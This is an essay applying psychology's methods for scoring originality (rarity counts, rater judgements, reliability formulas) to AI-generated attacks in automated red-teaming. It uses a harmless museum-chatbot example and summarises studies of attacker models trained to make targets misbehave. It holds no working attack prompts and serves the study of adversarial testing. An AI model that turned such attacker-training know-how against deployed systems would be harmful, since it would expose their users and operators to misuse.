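# Measuring the Originality of AI-Generated Adversarial Inputs with Tools from Creativity Research

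## What originality means and why adversarial testing needs it

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to write inputs that make another misbehave. Developers do it to find faults before the public does, and they often train the faulty model on the inputs they find. How much they learn depends on whether the attacks work, but also on whether they are new and differ from one another. Creativity researchers in psychology have studied how to score the originality of ideas for more than sixty years, mostly by asking people for unusual uses for objects such as bricks and paper clips. Much of what they learned, including what went wrong, also applies to attacks.

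### One attack, eight hundred times

"Red team" began as a military term. By the 1960s the US armed forces were using it for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and it later spread to computer security. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which leaves much unspecified. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six public cases and the research literature and found no agreement on what such testing should cover or how to judge its success.

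People used to write the test inputs by hand, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them instead, and their three steps are still the basic set-up. A language model called the attacker writes test inputs. The model under test, called the target, answers each one. A success judge, usually another program, decides whether the answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

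As a harmless example, suppose a museum instructs its visitor chatbot never to mention the weather. The attacker writes 1,000 visitor messages. The judge, a short program that searches the chatbot's replies for words like "rain" and "sunny", finds a forbidden word in 800 of them. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes, is therefore 80%.

Now suppose somebody reads the 800 messages, and every one of them asks what to wear. The attacker has found one fault and found it 800 times. A second attacker manages only 300 successes, but it gets them by asking about clothes, about the garden, about a flood in the museum's past and about a painting of a storm. The museum would learn more from the second attacker, and the success rate ranks it 50 points lower. (Success rates have troubles of their own, since laboratories use different judges and allow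 different numbers of tries.)

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive replies. They sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply, giving them 18,444 failures to examine. They then trained attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attackers for questions that drew offensive replies. One of these attackers succeeded more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Its success rate was more than ten times the untrained attacker's, but most of its questions relied on the same idea, so they gave a narrow picture of the chatbot's faults.

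Human testers do this as well. Feffer and colleagues describe people with limited time who kept probing the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful outputs there. Narrow methods do not always succeed more often than varied ones, and a tester can infer rather little about a method's variety from its success rate, or vice versa. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attack methods, includes some with high success and little variety, and others with plenty of variety and little success.

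Narrowness matters first because adversarial testing is meant to find failures nobody knew about. A developer with 800 questions about clothing learns how the target handles clothing questions, but not what happens when a visitor asks about the garden. Narrowness also matters when the developer trains the target on the successful attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that attackers trained with reinforcement learning lost well over a third of their variety as they became more successful, and argues that similar attacks give the target a narrower range of failures to learn from. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspect that such a loss leaves the target weaker against unfamiliar attacks, though they did not measure this directly.

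There is some evidence that variety helps the attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding an incentive for diversity slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kind of goal it had trained on but raised its success on unfamiliar goals. With some other settings, the same incentive made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

A narrow attacker can still be useful. If the museum has just repaired the clothing fault, 800 clothing questions are the right test of the repair. *OpenRT* recommends both kinds of attacker for roughly this reason, with varied methods for finding new weaknesses and narrow ones for testing known weaknesses. The problem arises when a tester cannot tell which kind produced the 80%.

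### Originality and effectiveness

By psychologists' standard definition, a creative idea is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in 2012 and traced it back to the 1950s. Originality is how new or uncommon an idea is relative to a stated body of other ideas. Effectiveness is whether the idea does its job. Psychologists have also called this usefulness, fit or appropriateness to the task, according to *Creativity* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

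The definition requires both originality and effectiveness because novelty alone is easy to produce. Kant remarked that "there can be original nonsense", and a random string of letters is almost certainly new, but it would probably be ineffective against the museum's chatbot. The 800th clothing question is effective but unoriginal. Red-teaming has relied on the attack success rate, which measures only effectiveness.

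Philosophers have debated whether harmful things can be creative, using examples such as ingenious murders and new methods of torture. Paisley Livingston argues that a creative thing need only be effective as a means to its intended end, whether that end is good or bad. This suits red-teaming well enough, since an attack can then count as creative even though its purpose is to cause misbehaviour. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think even this requirement is too strict. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, and argue that it may be creative even though it fails as a method of torture.

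Testers don't have to settle that dispute, but the example gives them a reason to record two scores instead of blending them into one. An attack built on a new idea may fail against the current version of a target but work against the next one, and a blended score wouldn't distinguish that attack from nonsense.

### The Alternate Uses Task and its four scores

Psychologists have mostly measured originality with divergent thinking tasks, which ask for many answers to an open question. The most common is the Alternate Uses Task, familiar from J. P. Guilford's work in the 1960s, which asks people to name unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *A systematic quantitative review of divergent thinking assessments* (2026) found that it was the most used task across 451 studies, and people usually get two to three minutes for it. *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking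 tests* (Forthmann, Paek and colleagues, 2020) analysed a typical set of answers. About 200 people were told to be creative and given two and a half minutes per object to list uses for a paper clip, a garbage bag and a rope. Together they produced 900 distinct uses.

Scoring such lists takes several decisions, which Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot (2019) lay out in *Scoring divergent thinking tests*. In their online supplement, they score the answers of an invented respondent who gives thirteen uses for a cardboard box.

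Fluency is the number of valid responses. This respondent gets 11, not counting "growing vegetables in it", which repeats "flowerpot", and "feed the box to your car", which is not a use. Flexibility is the number of different categories among the responses. Here it is 7, because some responses share a category. For example, a lampshade and a chair are both furniture, and a basketball hoop and hide-and-seek are both games. The simplest way to measure originality is to find the answers that nobody else gave. In an imagined sample of 143 people, three of the eleven qualify: a sieve, the basketball hoop and a tool for measuring a room. Elaboration, the fourth classic score, is the amount of detail in a response, and researchers often approximate it by length. "A sieve, with holes drilled in it" is more detailed than "plate".

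All four carry over to attacks, some more comfortably than others.

| Score | For uses of a box | For attacks | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Number of valid uses | Number of valid attacks | A model writes as many as its operator pays for |
| Flexibility | Number of categories | Number of strategy clusters, meaning groups of attacks that work in the same way although their wording differs | The count depends on who draws the boundaries; Tava used seven families |
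| Originality | Rarity among other people's answers | Newness relative to a stated set of other attacks | The score has no meaning until someone names the set |
| Elaboration | Detail in the answer | Detail in the attack, often its length | Attacks roughly doubled in length in two of Tava's three runs while their variety fell |

Fluency, the number of answers given, loses the most meaning when creativity measures designed for people are applied to AI-generated attacks. Listing uses for a brick for two minutes is hard for a person, so the number of answers is informative. Tava's three training runs produced 110,592 attacks, but the training schedule and budget determined that total.

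Evaluators must also decide what counts as "valid". The Alternate Uses Task excludes answers that are not uses at all, but a cardboard sieve counts even if it would fall apart when washed. Tava similarly excluded messages that were too short or too long, or that opened with a refusal, and left the judge to assess whether an attack succeeded. Counting only successful attacks as valid would change the values in every row of the table.

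### A new attack, a varied set, an inventive attacker

People use "creative" to describe a product, a process or a person, and they easily switch between these meanings when discussing red-teaming. This mixes up at least three separate questions: whether an attack is new, whether a set of attacks is varied, and whether the attacker is inventive.

Whether attacks are new and whether they differ from one another are separate questions. Suppose the museum's attacker copies one message from each chapter of a published catalogue of chatbot tricks. The set is varied, but nothing in it is new. If the attacker instead finds a trick that no catalogue contains and rewords it a thousand times, each message may count as new against the catalogue, but the set has hardly any diversity. Diversity is the degree to which the members of a set differ from one another, so it can't be scored one attack at a time.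 Creativity researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to score each response or a person's whole pool of ideas, and Reiter-Palmon and colleagues list it among the decisions that scorers must make and report.

Whether an attacker is inventive is the hardest of these questions to answer, because it concerns what the attacker would do in general, and one lucky find doesn't establish that. A tester would want to see the attacker produce new attacks repeatedly, against different targets and for different goals, and to know how many of the ideas came from the human who wrote its instructions. This inference is shaky even for people, and psychologists treat divergent thinking scores only as signs of creative potential.

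Some researchers would not call machines creative at all. Runco has proposed adding authenticity and intentionality to the standard definition of creativity, and holds that AI output lacks both even when it is original and effective. His argument is about the maker, so one can score the novelty of an attack, or the variety of a set of attacks, without taking a side.

### New to whom?

"New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. Her first example is schoolchildren, who come up with ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. A P-creative idea is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody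 else has had it before, "so far as we know". Newton's calculus was new to Newton even if Leibniz developed it first.

The psychological sense of originality is hard to apply to a language model. Newton gets credit for calculus because he did not copy it from Leibniz. An attacker model has trained on a huge amount of text, which may well include published attacks, and an outsider usually cannot check. A message that first appears in a test run may therefore be the model's own discovery or something from a web forum that it picked up in training.

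The historical sense has a different weakness, as Boden's "so far as we know" suggests. People compare an idea with a record of past ideas, and that record has gaps. So in practice every claim of novelty is relative to a reference set, the earlier or other ideas against which an idea counts as new.

The question about what to wear is as common as can be among the attacker's 1,000 messages, might be the first of its kind in the museum's file of past tests, and is surely old compared with everything people have ever tried on chatbots. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose. A museum deciding what to repair should use its own file. A researcher announcing a new class of attack needs to compare it with at least the published literature. An originality score is hard to interpret unless its reference set is reported with it.

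### Reliability and validity

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference set and produced a score, psychologists would ask whether the score is reliable and, as a separate question, whether it is valid.

Reliability is how consistent a score is across raters, items, samples or repetitions. For example, if two people rate the originality of the same hundred uses for a brick from 1 to 5 and put them in much the same order, the ratings are reliable across raters. If one person gives high ratings to the uses the other rates low, a use's score depends on who rated it.

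Validity is how strongly the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Suppose someone scores the brick answers for originality by counting their letters. Any two people who count carefully will agree, so the score is perfectly reliable. But a long answer can be ordinary, so the letter count is not a valid measure of originality.

Automated scores are especially prone to being reliable without being valid, because programs are so consistent. Tava sorted successful attacks into families with a program that compared each attack with seven short descriptions and picked the closest. The program should give the same labels if it is run twice on the same attacks. Its validity depends on whether a person who understood how the attacks work would sort them the same way, and Tava reports having no human labels to check against.

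## Scoring originality by how rarely an idea occurs

The usual way to score the originality of an idea is to count how many other people had it. If 200 people are asked what they would do with a rope, and 80 would tie something up with it while one would wear it as a wig, the wig is the more original use. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to judge whether the wig is a good idea. Psychologists have scored rarity since the 1950s and have found several faults with the method. Most of these would get worse if testers scored attacks the same way.

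### From answers to points

The scorer pools everyone's answers for one object, decides which to treat as the same, counts how many people gave each, and converts the counts to points. Forthmann and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people who name uses for a knife. A 1 means the person gave the answer.

| Use for a knife | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Share of people |
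|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Dart | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .50 |
| Screwdriver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .50 |
| Cake server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .25 |
| Stirring coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .50 |

Three common rules convert these shares into points. Uniqueness scoring, which Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan formalised in 1965, gives one point to an answer that only one person gave and nothing to any other answer. The cake server is the only such answer, so Person 4 gets 1 point and everyone else gets 0.

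Threshold scoring gives a point to every answer whose share falls below a fixed limit, often 5%. With four people, the lowest possible share is 25%, so nobody scores. A 5% limit requires at least 21 people for any answer to score, and with 21 to 40 people only unique answers score, which makes the rule identical to uniqueness scoring. The limit is also fairly arbitrary. Psychologists have used 1%, 5% and 10%, and *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* gives 20% as the convention.

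Weighted scoring uses the whole range of shares. An answer's weight is one minus its share, so the weapon gets 0, stirring coffee gets .50 and the cake server gets .75. The scorer then usually averages each person's weights. Person 4 gets (.00 + .75 + .50)/3 = .42, Persons 1 and 3 get .33, and Person 2 gets .25.

Different rules can give the same list quite different scores. The supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* describes an invented respondent who gave eleven valid uses for a cardboard box, and it lists how many of 143 people had each idea. Uniqueness scoring gives this respondent 3 points, and a 5% threshold would give 7. Two of those seven points are for a lampshade and a plate, which seven people (4.9%) each thought of. If one more person in the sample had named each, the score would have dropped to 5, even though the respondent's answers were the same.

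Weights avoid such sudden jumps, but they cluster near the top of the scale. The sieve, which nobody else thought of, has a weight of .993, and the lampshade has .951. Even a shelter for guinea pigs, which nearly a third of the sample named, gets .685. The eleven weights sum to 9.96, not far from the 11 that simply counting the answers would give.

### The judgements inside the count

Rarity scoring is less objective than its final arithmetic makes it look, because someone must first decide which answers are the same. For example, Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, ask whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same idea, which would mean that neither is unique.

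Forthmann and colleagues ignored differences that don't affect how the object works, so "drink milk" and "drink juice" are the same use for a cup. One person sorted all of the roughly 4,650 answers this way, which left the 900 distinct uses. A scorer who split ideas more finely would have found more unique answers in the same data. With one scorer, nobody can tell how far the results depend on that scorer's habits. Forthmann and colleagues recommend that at least two people sort the answers and settle disagreements by discussion.

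The scorer also has to decide which answers to throw out. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum quote a respondent who wrote "You know, that thing that hangs on a tree trunk". This answer is unintelligible and surely nobody else wrote it, so it earns a point under uniqueness scoring unless the scorer removes it. "Feed the box to your car" earned nothing in the cardboard-box example only because a person had already ruled it out. Scorers commonly drop bizarre answers like these, but Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) ask in *Rejoinder*, "bizarre according to whom?" They point out that someone who screens and merges answers is already acting as a rater, usually without a second rater to check against.

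Rarity scoring can still be useful, since most decisions about bricks are easy. But rarity scores need the same evidence of agreement between scorers that people expect of openly subjective ratings, and they often come without it.

### People who say more score more

The best-known fault of rarity scores is that they mostly measure how many answers a person gives. In a reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's data, Paul Silvia found a correlation of .89 between fluency (the number of answers) and uniqueness. The correlation was between latent variables, which estimate the two traits with the random noise of individual tasks removed. In a large reference sample for the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of creativity tests, the median correlation is .88. At that level, each score accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the other.

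Much of the correlation comes from summing the points, since each extra answer can add a point and none can lose one. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* describes two students who produce only rare solutions but get different totals because one produced more. A threshold such as 5% doesn't help much, since someone who gives twenty answers has more chances to fall below it than someone who gives four.

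Torrance and others have defended the correlation as real, because creative people have a lot of ideas. Silvia and colleagues reply in *Rejoinder* that this defence "feels like an admission of psychometric defeat". If the scores are interchangeable, they argue, the originality score adds nothing to a count of ideas, which takes far less work. Runco holds that originality scores still carry reliable information after one controls for fluency. Silvia and colleagues accept that many studies find effects independent of fluency, but they call these small to medium and think a correlation near .90 leaves too little separate information to analyse.

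Both sides could be partly right about people. The defence is much weaker for attacker models, because how much a model writes depends largely on its operator's budget.

### Large samples punish everyone

Uniqueness also depends on how many other people took the test. Silvia and colleagues explain in *A snapshot of creativity* that most answers will be unique in a sample of 20 people. If 200 more people take the test, many of those answers will turn up again and lose their points. In a huge sample, there might be no unique answers. The first 20 people would then look much less creative, even though their answers had not changed.

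Researchers disagree about whether thresholds solve this. The supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* treats a fixed percentage as an improvement because uniqueness scoring becomes stricter as the sample grows. A unique answer has a share of 2% in a sample of 50, but 0.1% in a sample of 1,000. *Rejoinder* doubts that 5% and 10% thresholds solve the problem, but its objection is the fluency problem again, that people who give more answers have more chances to pass. As a solution to the sample-size problem alone, a fixed percentage does seem better, provided that the sample is large enough to estimate the percentage.

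The Torrance tests instead give points to any answer that is "not unoriginal", so the standard doesn't depend on how many people take the test. But the .88 correlation with fluency comes from these same tests.

### Why the rarest ideas are measured worst

Using a small sample to avoid the problems of a large one gives poor estimates of how rare ideas are, especially for the rarest ideas, which earn the most points.

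Only one person in the sample of 200 named the rope wig. If 1 in 1,000 people would think of it, a sample of that size would contain exactly one wig about 16% of the time. The same is true if 1 in 70 would, so this result can't distinguish between the two rates, although one is fourteen times the other. The estimate for tying things up, which 80 of the 200 named, is much more precise. The true share very probably lies between 33% and 47%.

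Forthmann and colleagues turned this intuition into a measurement. They borrowed a model from educational testing, where it predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from the easiness of the question and the ability of the student. In their version each use has a propensity *b*, which is high for uses that come easily to mind, and each person has a parameter *t*, which is high for people who give many answers. The probability *P* that a given person names a given use is

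*P* = exp(*b* + *t*) / (1 + exp(*b* + *t*))

For a use with *b* = −4, this comes to 1.8% for a person with *t* = 0 and 4.7% for a more talkative person with *t* = 1.

Originality scoring depends on how precisely the data determine each *b*. The reliability of the estimates is one minus the ratio of the squared standard error of *b*, which measures its uncertainty, to the variance of *b* across all the uses, which measures how much the uses truly differ. For the paper clip, the average squared standard error was 0.32 and the variance 0.95, so the overall ("marginal") reliability was 1 − 0.32/0.95 = .66. It was .62 for the garbage bag and .67 for the rope. Forthmann and colleagues regard anything above .80 as good.

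Reliability varied widely around those averages. The most common uses had reliabilities of .97 or .98. Uses given by only one person had a reliability of about .50, so roughly half the variance in their estimated rarity was noise. These made up 379 of the 900 distinct uses, or 42%.

The pattern follows from the model. The information that a sample of *N* people carries about a use is roughly *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who name it. In a sample of 200, this is about 37 for a use that a quarter of people name and about 1 for a use that one person names. The information peaks when half the sample names a use, but hardly any answers to an open question are that common. Uniqueness scoring therefore gives points only to the uses about which the sample carries the least information. Forthmann and colleagues write that, in practice, the people with the highest originality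 scores have the least reliable ones.

They then drew smaller samples from their 202 participants, 100 times at each size, to see how quickly precision falls.

| People in the sample | Paper clip | Garbage bag | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .14 | .03 | .12 |
| 100 | .47 | .39 | .47 |
| 150 | .59 | .54 | .60 |
| About 200 (full sample) | .66 | .62 | .67 |

Estimates of how rarely an idea occurs are nearly useless with a sample of 50 people, and some studies of divergent thinking use 30. Wallach and Kogan's classic study had 151. Forthmann and colleagues extrapolate that a reliability above .80 would require 300 to 400 people, and they warn that even this may not be enough for unique answers.

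The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the model predicted fewer unique answers than the data contained for all three objects, and one person did the sorting. I don't expect either problem to reverse the finding, because the lack of information about rare events doesn't depend on this model.

Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose 2% of the population would give a particular answer, and a scorer wants to show that its share is below 5%. The supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates that the scorer needs 259 people for an 80% chance of showing this for that one answer. An answer with a true share of 4.9% would require far more people.

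Reliability also depends on how open the task is. Of the three objects, the garbage bag drew the most distinct uses, which spread the answers more thinly and made its scores the least reliable. Forthmann and colleagues expect even lower reliability for tasks that are more open than naming uses. For small studies, they suggest taking the frequencies from a separate, large reference sample, or scoring originality with raters or distance in meaning instead of rarity.

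### Combining a person's answers

To compare people, a scorer has to combine the scores of the answers on each person's list, and lists differ in length. The common choices are the sum, the mean, the best score, and the mean of the best few. The cardboard-box respondent's answers show how these differ under a graded threshold rule from the 1960s, which gives 4 points to answers with a frequency below 1%, fewer points to more common ones, and none to those at 15% or above.

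| Rule | Score for the box | What a longer list does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 23 | Adds points and never removes any |
| Mean | 2.09 | Lowers the score if the extra answers are ordinary |
| Best answer | 4 | Gives more chances of one high score |
| Mean of the best three | 4 | Gives more chances of several high scores |

The sum is fully subject to the fluency problem. The mean largely removes it but introduces another bias. *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment* (Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek, 2025) describes how people who write down everything that occurs to them may get a lower mean than people who report only their best ideas, even when their best ideas are just as good. Scoring only each person's best few answers avoids this penalty but requires choosing how many to count.

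Pellegrino and colleagues compared these rules on the answers of 201 of the people in the paper clip, garbage bag and rope data, using ratings of creativity from 1 to 5 in place of rarity. The mean had almost no correlation with fluency (−.02), while the mean of the best four had a correlation of .57. This is lower than the correlations near .90 for summed rarity scores, but still well above zero. People who give more answers have more chances to produce a good one. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of a brilliant idea on each try has a 41% chance of at least one after five tries and over 99% after fifty.

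Whether to correct an originality score for the number of ideas a person lists depends on what the score is for. If people get good ideas by having many, part of the correlation between list length and originality reflects creativity, and the scorer should leave it in. The correlation is an artefact if the lists differ in length because some people had more time.

Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, ran a broader comparison with 300 people recruited online. They checked each rule's reliability, and tested its validity by correlating the scores with people's real-life creative behaviour, their beliefs about their own creativity, and the personality trait of openness to experience. Every alternative to summing reduced the influence of fluency. Reliability tended to rise with the number of answers included,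 and was decent only with at least three. Validity was highest for the best three answers and for snapshot scoring, in which a rater gives the whole list one mark. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments*, which used language models to score the answers, also supports using the best three.

Scoring each person's best three ideas therefore seems a sensible default when ideas are rated. It works less well with rarity points, because every unique answer earns the same maximum. Anyone with three unique answers gets the top score, so the rule cannot distinguish between the top scorers, who are usually the people of interest.

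Best-answer rules also discard most of the data, so they tend to be less reliable than the mean. In *Don’t Throw the “Bad” Ideas Away!*, Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty instead rank all of a person's answers from best to worst and fit a line to the scores. The line's height at the first rank estimates how good the person's best idea is, and its slope shows how quickly quality drops after that. Because every answer affects the line, one lucky idea has less influence. In ratings of 226 students' uses for a brick and a knife, the mean had a reliability of .72, and versions of the new method reached .92 to .94. The scores' correlations with other measures, such as reasoning ability and openness, improved only modestly.

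### What would happen with attacks

Psychologists have applied frequency scoring to negotiation tactics, scientific problem-finding and melodies, so a tester could also apply it to attacks. But the evidence above comes from people, so extending it to attacks is reasoning by analogy.

To score originality this way, a tester must decide whether to count messages or attackers. The Alternate Uses Task measures the share of people who had an idea, counting each person once per idea. A red-teaming exercise may have three attackers and 100,000 messages. Perez and colleagues' attacker, for example, put "invisible" in 78% of its questions. If the tester counts messages, the idea is extremely common and gets a weight of .22. Counting attackers would make the same idea unique and give it the highest score, provided no other attacker used the word. This is closer to what psychologists do, but three attackers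 are an even smaller sample than the four people with the knife. Running one model 300 times would not fix this, because the runs would share the same tendencies, unlike 300 strangers.

Merging similar ideas matters even more for attacks than for bricks. The museum's first attacker sent 800 successful messages asking what to wear. If no two messages match, a program that compares exact wording gives the attacker 800 points for uniqueness, while a person who groups messages by how they work counts all 800 as one very common idea and gives no points. Grouping can also be too coarse. With Tava's seven families, an attack's share can take at most seven values, so a clever new variant scores the same as the most overused attack in its family.

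An attacker's summed originality points can rise just because it makes more attempts. Suppose the museum runs the same attacker twice, once for 1,000 messages and once for 10,000, and in both runs one message in fifty contains an idea that is missing from the museum's file of past tests. The short run scores 20 points and the long run scores 200, although the attacker is equally original in both. The mean is .02 for both runs, so it is the right measure here.

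The mean can still depend on the length of a run, because attackers may change as they go. People's later answers tend to be more creative than their first few, although the title of a reanalysis of the paper clip, garbage bag and rope data describes the effect as *“Robust” but Tiny*. Attackers in training can instead become more repetitive, as Tava's did while becoming more successful. A longer run could then have a lower mean because it contains more of the repetitive late phase. It is cleaner to give every attacker the same number of attempts, or to score equally large random samples from each run. Equal numbers of attempts also make it fair to compare best-three scores, which are probably closer to what a developer looking for a serious new fault cares about.

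An attack's originality score can fall as the database of attacks grows. The museum's file starts the year with 200 messages, only one of which asks about the garden. By December the file holds 20,000 messages, and several mention the garden. An attacker tested in January will therefore look more original than an identical one tested in December. The lower score is correct if the museum wants to know in December whether the attack is new to it, but it is misleading for comparing the two attackers, because their scores differ only because they were tested at different times.

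The obvious repair is to freeze a dated copy of the file and score every attacker against that copy, much as the Torrance tests use fixed norms. The frozen copy slowly goes stale, so the museum would have to replace it now and then and rescore the old attackers when it does. A bigger file also doesn't guarantee better estimates of rarity. If most of its 20,000 messages come from two or three attackers, it records what those attackers like to do, and an attack that appears in it once is still the kind whose rarity is hardest to estimate. (Attacks seen only once do have another use, since statisticians can use them to estimate how many kinds nobody has seen yet.)

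A random string of letters gets the highest possible rarity score because it matches nothing in any file. A psychologist can strike out a few dozen meaningless answers by hand, but nobody can read 100,000 messages, and an attacker that learns from a rarity reward would be rewarded for producing more gibberish. It could also add random characters to the same clothing question so that each copy counts as new, unless the program that merges messages ignores the padding.

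A filter for readable text would remove most of this, but it could also remove a string that looks meaningless to a person and still gets the chatbot to talk about rain. Such a string is a real fault, and possibly a very original one. With attacks, the tester can find out whether a string is merely bizarre by sending it to the target, rather than relying on how it looks to a person. The tester should still record the result separately from originality, so that a new idea that narrowly fails keeps its originality points.

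## Scoring originality by human judgement

A scorer can ask people to rate how original an idea is instead of counting how many people had it. A rater can see that wearing a rope as a wig is odder than wearing it as a belt, even if each answer appears only once in the sample. A rater can also give the lowest mark to an answer that makes no sense, and doesn't have to mark more harshly because more people took the test. But the score then depends on who the raters are and what they think originality is, and psychologists disagree about how much a researcher should try to control that.

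### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

The best-known method, the consensual assessment technique, places almost no controls on human judgement. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set it out in 1982, arguing that nobody can write down objective criteria for creativity but that people who know a field recognise it when they see it. She defined a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative".

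*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. Everyone in the study does the same open-ended task, such as making a paper collage in about fifteen minutes. The researcher recruits judges who know the field, typically about ten artists or art teachers for collages. Each judge sees the collages in a different random order and rates how creative they are compared with one another, not with great works of art. When the task is new, the judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made the collages are.

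The judges work alone because, if they conferred, one persuasive judge could produce the agreement. The researcher gives them no training and no definition of originality, because if they all applied the researcher's definition, their agreement would mostly show that they could follow instructions.

Agreement depends on the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between pairs of judges, *r*:

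reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If two judges' ratings correlate at .33 on average, ten judges have a reliability of 3.3/3.97 = .83, while three would have only .60. Hennessey and colleagues accept .70 or higher. Once the judges reach that level, the researcher averages their ratings to get the product's score.

Researchers have applied these rules loosely. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries (2019), found studies with as few as two judges and as many as 134, using scales of three to ten points. One design apparently required more than 3,500 ratings from each judge, and it is hard to believe that anyone can compare that many ideas with one another.

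### Uncommon, remote and clever

Artists who can judge collages are easy to find, but as Silvia and colleagues remark, it is hard to say who would be an expert on uses for a brick. Researchers who score divergent thinking tasks therefore tend to use research assistants as judges and, unlike Amabile, give them guidelines and some training.

Raters usually follow guidelines from Guilford's group, which in the 1950s described creative ideas as uncommon, remote and clever. An uncommon use is one that few people would think of, a remote use is far from what people ordinarily do with the object, and a clever use strikes the rater as witty or insightful. The rater weighs all three and gives a single mark, often from 1 to 5. Propping a door open with a brick rates poorly on all three. Posting the brick to a stranger is uncommon and fairly remote, but a rater might not find it clever.

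A single mark does not show how a rater weighed the criteria. Two raters may both give the posted brick a 3 for different reasons.

Trained raters can agree fairly well on single ideas. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, three judges used these criteria plus a fourth, appropriateness (whether an idea is practical and useful). The reliability was .66 for one judge's ratings and .85 for the average of three. Appropriateness would be a poor criterion for attacks because it mixes effectiveness back into the score.

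### Top-two and snapshot scores

Rating every idea takes a lot of work, so Silvia and colleagues tested top-two scoring, which counts only the two ideas each person picks as their best on a task. They had 226 students list creative uses for a brick and a knife, with three minutes for each, and then circle their two best ideas on each list. Three raters scored all 3,224 responses, which took 9,672 ratings. The responses were in alphabetical order, so the raters didn't know which came from the same student or which ones the student had circled.

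In snapshot scoring, a quicker method, three other raters gave each handwritten list a single mark. This took 1,356 ratings, about 14% as many as scoring each response separately. These raters could see the spelling mistakes and, as Silvia and colleagues note, any "sparkly lavender gel pen".

To compare the validity of the two scores, Silvia and colleagues tested how strongly each was related to the students' personalities and subjects of study. Five broad personality traits explained 48.3% of the variance in top-two scores and 15.5% of the variance in snapshot scores. Students who were more open to experience scored higher, and more conscientious students scored lower, as in earlier research. Students of creative subjects such as fine art also scored higher than other students, by about 1.7 standard deviations on top-two scoring and 1.0 on snapshots. Both relationships were stronger for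 top-two scores, but the estimates are imprecise. The standardised effect of openness on top-two scores, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from .25 to .91.

Top-two scoring may take less work than it appears to. If the raters had scored only the circled ideas, they would have needed about 2,700 ratings, which is twice as many as for snapshots rather than seven times as many.

Like other rules that keep only the best answers, top-two scoring is somewhat less reliable than averaging all responses. In *Engaging in Creativity Broadens Attentional Scope*, three trained coders had a reliability of .81 for the average of all of a person's responses and .68 for the top two. Scoring three ideas again seems reasonable. When people choose their own best ideas, allowing more time makes the scores more reliable, but the scores agree best with other measures of creativity when people choose about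 three ideas and have two to three minutes for the task.

Top-two scores also depend on how well people can pick out their own best ideas. If a tester asked an attacker model to pick its two most original attacks, a low score could mean that the model produced no original attacks or that it picked the wrong ones. Having raters score a random sample of the model's attacks would avoid this ambiguity.

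### How many raters and how many objects

A high originality rating for someone's ideas about uses for a brick may mean that the person is original, that bricks suit them, or that the rater is generous. A generalizability study estimates how much each of these contributes, so a researcher can use it to decide whether to spend money on more raters or on more objects.

In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) hired three people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to rate the answers of 80 of the same students. Each received $16 to rate 2,091 responses over two days, with written instructions but no training. The scale ran from "very obvious" to "very imaginative". The researchers left out the word "creative" because people have their own ideas of what it means.

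In the scores for students' uses of a brick and a knife, 24% of the variance came from real differences between the students. Another 27% came from some raters being harsher than others, and 20% from students doing better with one object than with the other. Only 1% came from raters favouring different students, so the raters largely agreed on how the students ranked, even though they disagreed about how high the marks should be.

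Harshness doesn't matter for comparing students if every rater marks every student, so the reliability of a comparison leaves it out:

reliability = *V*(student) / [*V*(student) + *V*(student × object)/*n*(objects) + *V*(student × rater)/*n*(raters) + *V*(rest)/(*n*(objects) × *n*(raters))]

Each *V* is a variance. Hass and colleagues estimate the four variances at .167, .139, .008 and .096. Putting these values into the formula gives the reliability of different designs.

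| Raters | Objects | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | .65 |
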